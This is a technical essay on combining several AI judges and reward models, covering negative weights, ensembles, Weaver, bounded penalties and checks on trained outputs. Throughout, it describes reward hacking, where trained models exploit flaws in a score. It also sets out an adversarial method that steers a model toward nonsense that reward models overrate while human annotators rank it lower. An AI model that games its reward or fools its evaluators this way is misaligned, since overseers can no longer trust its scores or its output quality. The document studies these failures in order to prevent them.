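Research on crowdsourcing, in which many people label data online, offers some guarantees against deliberate errors. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) presents a method that needs no trusted labels. It assumes that at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers are honest, meaning that they err independently, are better than chance, and have the same error rate on every item. The rest can do anything, including collude.

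If workers j and k have error rates εⱼ and εₖ, they agree with probability

1 − εⱼ − εₖ + 2εⱼεₖ + 2cⱼₖ,

where cⱼₖ is the covariance between their error rates across items. Honest workers have a covariance of zero with everyone. Only one set of error rates can fit all the agreement rates and also include enough honest workers, so the method can work out who is reliable. One version then gives suspected adversaries a weight of zero. If only half the workers are honest, two opposite solutions can fit equally well.

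Kleindessner and Awasthi's method tolerates almost half the workers being adversaries on a large panel, but a smaller share on a small one, because it needs two extra honest workers. It tolerates none on a panel of five, two on a panel of nine and four on a panel of thirteen. It also needs the honest majority to err independently, which real AI judges don't. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows for more adversaries, in principle up to five out of nine for pass-or-reject verdicts, but it needs additional information and assumes that adversaries can't see the honest workers' answers.

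With a few trusted labels, a panel can be useful even when most of its raters are unreliable. The method in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are best. If a third of the raters are reliable, there can be at most three separate groups of that size, and the person running the panel can find the reliable one by rating some items personally. The number of items they need to rate depends on the desired precision but doesn't grow with the total number of items.

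Those ratings are essential when reliable raters are a minority, because adversaries could look the same as the reliable raters by copying their behaviour exactly except for shuffling which items get which scores.

The theorem doesn't cover a typical AI panel, which has too few judges. It requires each rater to grade a number of items proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), multiplied by the ratio of items to raters. Here α is the share of reliable raters, β is the share of items to select and ε is the permitted loss in quality. Since a rater can't grade more items than there are, the number of raters must be at least proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴). Even when α, β and ε are all one half, that expression equals 256.

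Steinhardt and colleagues collect their own ratings after everyone else has finished, so adversaries can't adapt to them. A team that suspects a judge can do the same with a panel of any size by collecting all the verdicts on a batch, then having people label a random sample of the items. Because the judge's votes are fixed before the sample is chosen, it can't vote differently on the labeled items, and the labels give a fair estimate of whether reversing its votes would improve the panel's decisions on that batch. The team has to collect new labels for the next batch.

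## Negative weights in reward models used for training

When developers train a language model on a panel's combined score, the weights influence which outputs the panel later grades. The model generates many outputs, and training gradually makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score has a flaw, the model tends to end up producing outputs that exploit it. The score then keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

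Weights that suit ordinary outputs may therefore be wrong for the outputs that training produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model must be reliable on the kinds of output that training favors, as well as predict the existing labels well. A negative weight adds another danger because it raises the combined score of anything that the subtracted reward model scores badly, including nonsense.

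### Subtracting a shared preference for length

Suppose two imaginary reward models respond to an answer's quality, q, and its length, L:

M₁ = q + 0.5L

M₂ = 0.2q + L

Subtracting half of the second score from the first cancels the length term and leaves 0.9q. The second model gives better answers slightly higher scores, so it isn't inverted. Subtracting its score helps because it mostly measures a bias that the first model shares.

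If the developers subtract 0.7 of the second score instead, they get 0.86q − 0.2L, which rewards short answers. The mistake hardly matters on ordinary answers. If quality and length are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the score's correlation with quality is 0.97, compared with 0.89 for the first model alone. A test on labelled answers would correctly show that subtracting 0.7 is an improvement.

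The mistake matters more when the score becomes a training target. Training usually includes a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. A smaller β means stronger optimization. If quality and length can vary independently and are normally distributed, the optimal trained model shifts length by length's coefficient divided by β. The table shows the resulting typical answer length, assuming answers start at about 400 words and one unit of length is a doubling. The first row is for picking the highest-scoring of 100 sampled answers without any training.

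| Strength of optimization | M₁ alone | M₁ − 0.5M₂ | M₁ − 0.7M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 answers | 870 words | 400 words | 270 words |
| Training, β = 0.5 | 800 words | 400 words | 300 words |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 12,800 words | 400 words | 100 words |
| Training, β = 0.05 | 410,000 words | 400 words | 25 words |

Subtracting too much does little harm under mild optimization, but strong optimization makes answers shorter and shorter. In practice, a 25-word answer often can't be as good as a 400-word one, but the trained model would still halve its answer whenever doing so lowered quality by less than 0.23 units (0.2/0.86).

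Using the first model alone is worse, though. No model would write 410,000 words, and the formulas would stop describing the scores long before that. In this example, subtracting with any weight up to about 0.91 gives length less influence, relative to quality, than it has in the first model's score. So the risk of getting the weight somewhat wrong isn't a good reason to avoid subtraction.

### When the subtracted model meets nonsense

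A stronger reason to avoid negative weights in training is that the formulas describe only ordinary answers. Suppose the trained model produces a meaningless string. The first reward model, which was not trained on anything like it, gives it −1, and the second gives it −10. With the supposedly perfect weight of −0.5 on the second model, the string scores −1 + 5 = 4. An ordinary answer would need a quality 4.4 standard deviations above average to match that, so training would favour the string.

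Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a negative weight to produce bad answers on purpose. They trained a language model to raise one reward model's score and lower another's, with 8 to 12 times as much weight on the second. They also encouraged the language model to keep the first score above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

The trained model drifted into low-quality text, some of it nonsense. The team tested this on three leading reward models. In 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the target reward model, that model scored the new answer above an ordinary one while human annotators ranked it below. Simply training on the target reward model for three times as long as gave the best results produced this disagreement in only 18% to 24% of cases.

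The attack's success depended heavily on the size of the negative weight. In a simulated version of the experiment, the attack met a stricter standard of success 93% of the time with the large negative weight, but only 16% when both reward models had equal weight. A correction of −0.5 is smaller still. The experiment therefore shows what a large negative weight rewards, but not how often a small one would go wrong.

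### Averages, worst cases and variance penalties

Most research on training with several reward models has avoided negative weights. Thomas Coste and three co-authors studied ensembles, meaning groups of reward models that score the same outputs, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues did the same in *Helping or Herding?* later that year. Researchers have mainly combined the scores in three ways:

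- the average of the scores;
- the worst case, which is the lowest score that any member gives;
- a variance-penalized score, which is the average minus λ times a measure of how much the members disagree.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarizes this early work. Ensembles often reduced reward hacking, especially when their members differed before learning from human preferences, but some exploits survived because every member made the same mistake.

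The variance-penalized score can behave as if one member had a negative weight. Suppose three reward models give an answer 5, 5 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so with λ = 1 the combined score is 4.59. If the third model raises its score to 9, the combined score falls to 4.45, because the standard deviation rises by more than the average does.

This is much safer than a fixed negative weight, because only a member that scores an answer well above the others can get a negative weight. A member that scores the answer below the average always has a positive weight, so a model can't raise its reward by producing an answer that one member scores very low.

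The penalty helps more when the outputs are strange. In the simulation by Bukharin and colleagues, disagreement between two reward models correlated with true quality at only −0.05 on ordinary answers, but at −0.70 on answers from the adversarially trained model. The penalty therefore mostly adds noise until training has gone badly wrong, when disagreement becomes a good warning sign.

None of the three rules can remove an error that all members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the average of n unbiased reward models falls short of the best achievable result by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the trained model closer to what the biased average rewards.

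In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four small language models, including the one being trained, judged answers to school maths problems. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities of answering "Yes", which was smoother than a single judge's reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab work out how much a search can exploit. If someone samples K answers and picks the one with the highest combined score, that score will on average exceed the answer's true quality by at most

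√(2v × log K),

plus any constant offset for the prompt. Here v is roughly the variance of the combined score's error, and the bound requires that very large errors be rare. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 only doubles the bound, so picking among sampled answers is a fairly gentle kind of optimization.

The formula also holds for negative weights, and when the correlations are known, the weights that minimize v may be negative, as with the precise and noisy judges discussed earlier. But v has to describe the answers the search produces. Afrin and Shihab warn that their guarantee doesn't cover training in which the model and the errors change together, which is when a negative weight is most dangerous.

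They also compared six ways of combining five reward models on 120 maths problems, with 32 answers per problem from a very weak language model. The language model got at least one answer right on 44 of the problems.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer picked |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Average | 12 |
| Worst case | 13 |
| Average with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
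| Weights based on correlated errors | 13 |

No rule was clearly better than the average. But the weights based on correlated errors couldn't go below zero, so the experiment didn't test negative weights. Also, only 3% of the sampled answers were correct, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

### Weaver and selection among sampled answers

Selection has a second advantage over training. The generator doesn't change, so the candidates remain ordinary answers, much like the ones from which the weights came. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to combine many weak judges for this purpose. It uses the same 33 reward models and AI judges as their experiments with labelled data, but needs very few labels:

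1. Rescale each judge's scores so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Turn the scores into passes and rejections, using labels for about 1% of the questions to set the thresholds.
3. Remove judges that pass nearly everything or almost nothing.
4. Fit a latent-truth model to the remaining verdicts, assuming independent errors, and pick the answer most likely to be right.

The cut-offs in the third step depend on the share of answers that are right. If that share is between 20% and 80%, Weaver removes judges that pass less than 20% or more than 80% of answers. If it is below 20%, Weaver removes only judges that pass more than 80%. If it is above 80%, Weaver removes only judges that pass less than 20%.

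The table shows results from 2025 with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, a model now well behind the best.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of ten top-ranked reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
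| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the gap between the first answer and perfect selection, while an unweighted average of reward models barely helped. Removing both kinds of extreme judge raised Weaver's accuracy on GPQA from 52.0% to 72.7%, but added about one percentage point or less on the other three data sets. Removing only the judges that rejected nearly everything worked better on MATH500 and MMLU Pro, so the best filter depends on the task, and choosing it requires labels.

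The filter uses only the share of answers a judge passes, regardless of whether those answers are right, so it would keep an inverted judge that passes half of all answers. The lenient judge from the discussion of confusion matrices would pass 85.5% of answers when half are right, so Weaver would remove it even though its rejections are informative.

Weaver has no separate step for reversing an inverted judge, but if the latent-truth model estimated a negative J for a judge, its weights would count that judge's verdicts in reverse. This carries the usual risk that shared errors make a good judge look inverted, but Weaver only selects among 100 ordinary answers, so the worst outcome is a poor choice. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest using Weaver's verdicts to train language models but leave this to future work, so its success at selecting answers isn't evidence that its weights would remain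 reliable as a training target.

### Do published training pipelines use negative weights?

No published pipeline seems to train a model for ordinary use with a negative weight on a whole judge or reward model. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because many developers don't publish their reward formulas. The clearest published use of such a weight is the experiment in which Bukharin and colleagues set out to produce bad answers.

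The formulas that are public mostly have positive weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a reward model from Nvidia that predicts five ratings for each answer. For training, they combined three of them:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

The score leaves out complexity and verbosity instead of subtracting them. Its weights are the ones that best separated good answers from bad ones on a benchmark. Training a language model on this score barely changed its average answer length, which went from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. But the training reduced the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 60.3% to 56.3%, so avoiding a length bias didn't prevent other problems.

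More recent research follows the same pattern. *PoEM* (2026), which tries to predict the outcome of training from existing models, uses eleven mixtures of reward-model scores, all with positive weights, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three different reward models.

The closest match to the example with two reward models is ArmoRM, which scores answers on 19 objectives. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They found that most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity. Their method combines the scores using only weights of zero or more, so any mixture would have inherited the bias. Before combining the scores, they therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference data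 set.

This rule can subtract too much. If we apply it to the imaginary reward models, with quality and length unrelated, it would subtract 0.67 times the second score instead of 0.5, leaving about 0.87q − 0.17L. The second score also depends slightly on quality, so to remove all correlation with it, the rule must also offset the part that comes from quality, which it does by penalizing length.

The rule also goes wrong if longer answers are better in the reference data. Human ratings of helpfulness and verbosity correlated at 0.26 in the original HelpSteer data set and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. If the second model measured only length, the rule would subtract 0.76 times its score at a correlation of 0.26, and 0.56 times at 0.06. Subtracting 0.5 times the score would cancel the length bias in both cases.

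ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, and the reward model it was built on scored 83.6, but the two differed in several ways, so the subtraction may not explain the improvement. The benchmark also involves no optimization, so the result can't show how the penalty behaves as a training target. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) trains a language model on a mix of helpfulness and verbosity scores, with weights that users can adjust. The same arithmetic would work with a negative weight on verbosity for users who want short answers.

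Subtracting a verbosity score is easier to justify than subtracting the score of a general-purpose reward model. Developers know what a verbosity score is meant to measure and can check it by counting words, but a response can get a low score from a general reward model for many different reasons.

### Repairing the reward model first

If developers could remove a bias from the reward model itself, they wouldn't need to subtract it. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove style bias from a reward model by reweighting its training examples. They estimated how each example affected the model's performance on *RM-Bench*, calculated weights that should reduce the bias, and retrained the model.

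| Pairs in *RM-Bench* | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer better styled | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Wrong answer better styled | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The repaired model no longer scores below chance when the wrong answer is better styled, but its accuracy on pairs with the same style fell slightly. Repair removed much of the preference for style without making the model better at recognising right answers. Subtracting another model's score can do no more than this even when it succeeds, and unlike repair, it rewards outputs for getting a low score from that model.

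The method also sharply reduced accuracy on safety prompts that the model should answer, and the team traced most of this drop to a small class of training examples. A more detailed target gave a smaller gain of 10.2 points on the pairs where the wrong answer was better styled, but raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. It also lowered the score on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points.

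### Putting bounds on the weights

If developers use a negative weight, they should limit how much it can add to any one output's score. Keeping the weight small isn't enough, because a small negative weight times an extremely low score is still a large bonus. In the nonsense example, developers could treat any score below −2 from the second reward model as −2. The meaningless string would then score −1 + 1 = 0, the same as an average answer, and training would not favor it over a good one.

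*Think When You Need* (2025) goes further with a length penalty that can't change the order of the answers. For each of N answers to the same prompt, it finds the gap between that answer's score and the next lower score, and counts the shorter answers that score at least as well. The penalty is the gap times this count, divided by N. Since the count is always less than N, the penalty is smaller than the gap, so a longer answer with a higher score still ranks above a shorter one with a lower score.

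Suppose three answers score 8, 7 and 3, and the best one is also the shortest. The second answer scores 4 points more than the third, and one better answer is shorter, so its penalty is 4/3. Its score falls to 5.67, which is still above 3. A similar limit on a subtracted reward model could let it separate answers that the other models score almost equally, without reversing those models' ranking. This relies on the other models ranking the answers correctly.

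Several small penalties can also add up to outweigh the positive rewards. This happened in *RLNVR* (2025), where a model received separate penalties for repetition, lack of variety, echoing the prompt and other faults, and learned to repeat familiar text as the safest option. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance. The paper recommends keeping the total below half of the typical positive reward, but it gives the original total as 0.85 in one place and 2.8 in another, so this is a rough rule of thumb at best.

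Bounding a bonus isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bounded bonus for text to which a reference model assigns high probability. A response could earn the bonus only if it satisfied at least some of the user's formatting and content constraints. The model still learned to write long, repetitive responses. Their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

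The bonus was exploitable because nothing else in the reward measured how well the response answered the request. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a related problem with weighted sums, in which a model can make up for lost correctness points with easier points for good-looking behaviour. A bounded term is therefore safe only if the rest of the score rewards real quality strongly enough that exploiting the bounded term doesn't raise the total.

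### Checking the trained model's own outputs

Labels collected before training can't show whether a weight still works on the model's new outputs. Developers can find out by pausing training at intervals, sampling answers from the current model and an earlier version, and having people compare them. If the current model's answers have higher combined scores but win fewer than half of the comparisons, training has started to exploit the score.

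This takes as many comparisons as showing that a judge is inverted, for example about 195 if the new answers win 40% of the time. Some of the labels should go to answers where the negative term contributes most, since a random sample may contain few of them. The developers can then refit the weights on the new labels before continuing training, or set the negative weight to zero if its benefit has disappeared.

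New examples can also improve the reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their adversarial answers to a reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. The procedure took about three times as much computing as normal training.

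Automatic labelling worked for these pairs because the adversarial answers were nearly always bad. The method finds only answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses answers that both score too highly. People labelling the trained model's outputs could catch those too.

Between rounds of human labelling, developers can track a held-out judge, one that doesn't contribute to the training score. If the training score rises while the held-out judge's score falls, they should stop and investigate. A steady or rising held-out score is not reliable evidence that training is going well, because the held-out judge may share the panel's errors or fail to recognise strange outputs as bad. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B reward model, human annotators confirmed that the attack had succeeded in 83% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed it in 71% and Llama 405B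 in only 24%, so a team relying on Llama 405B would have missed most of the successful attacks.

Held-out judges can also contradict each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different model families. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one tended to prefer the answers the other marked down. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing checks that work in different ways, such as a held-out judge and a program that verifies the final answer. No such program exists for open-ended writing, so the second check has to come from people.
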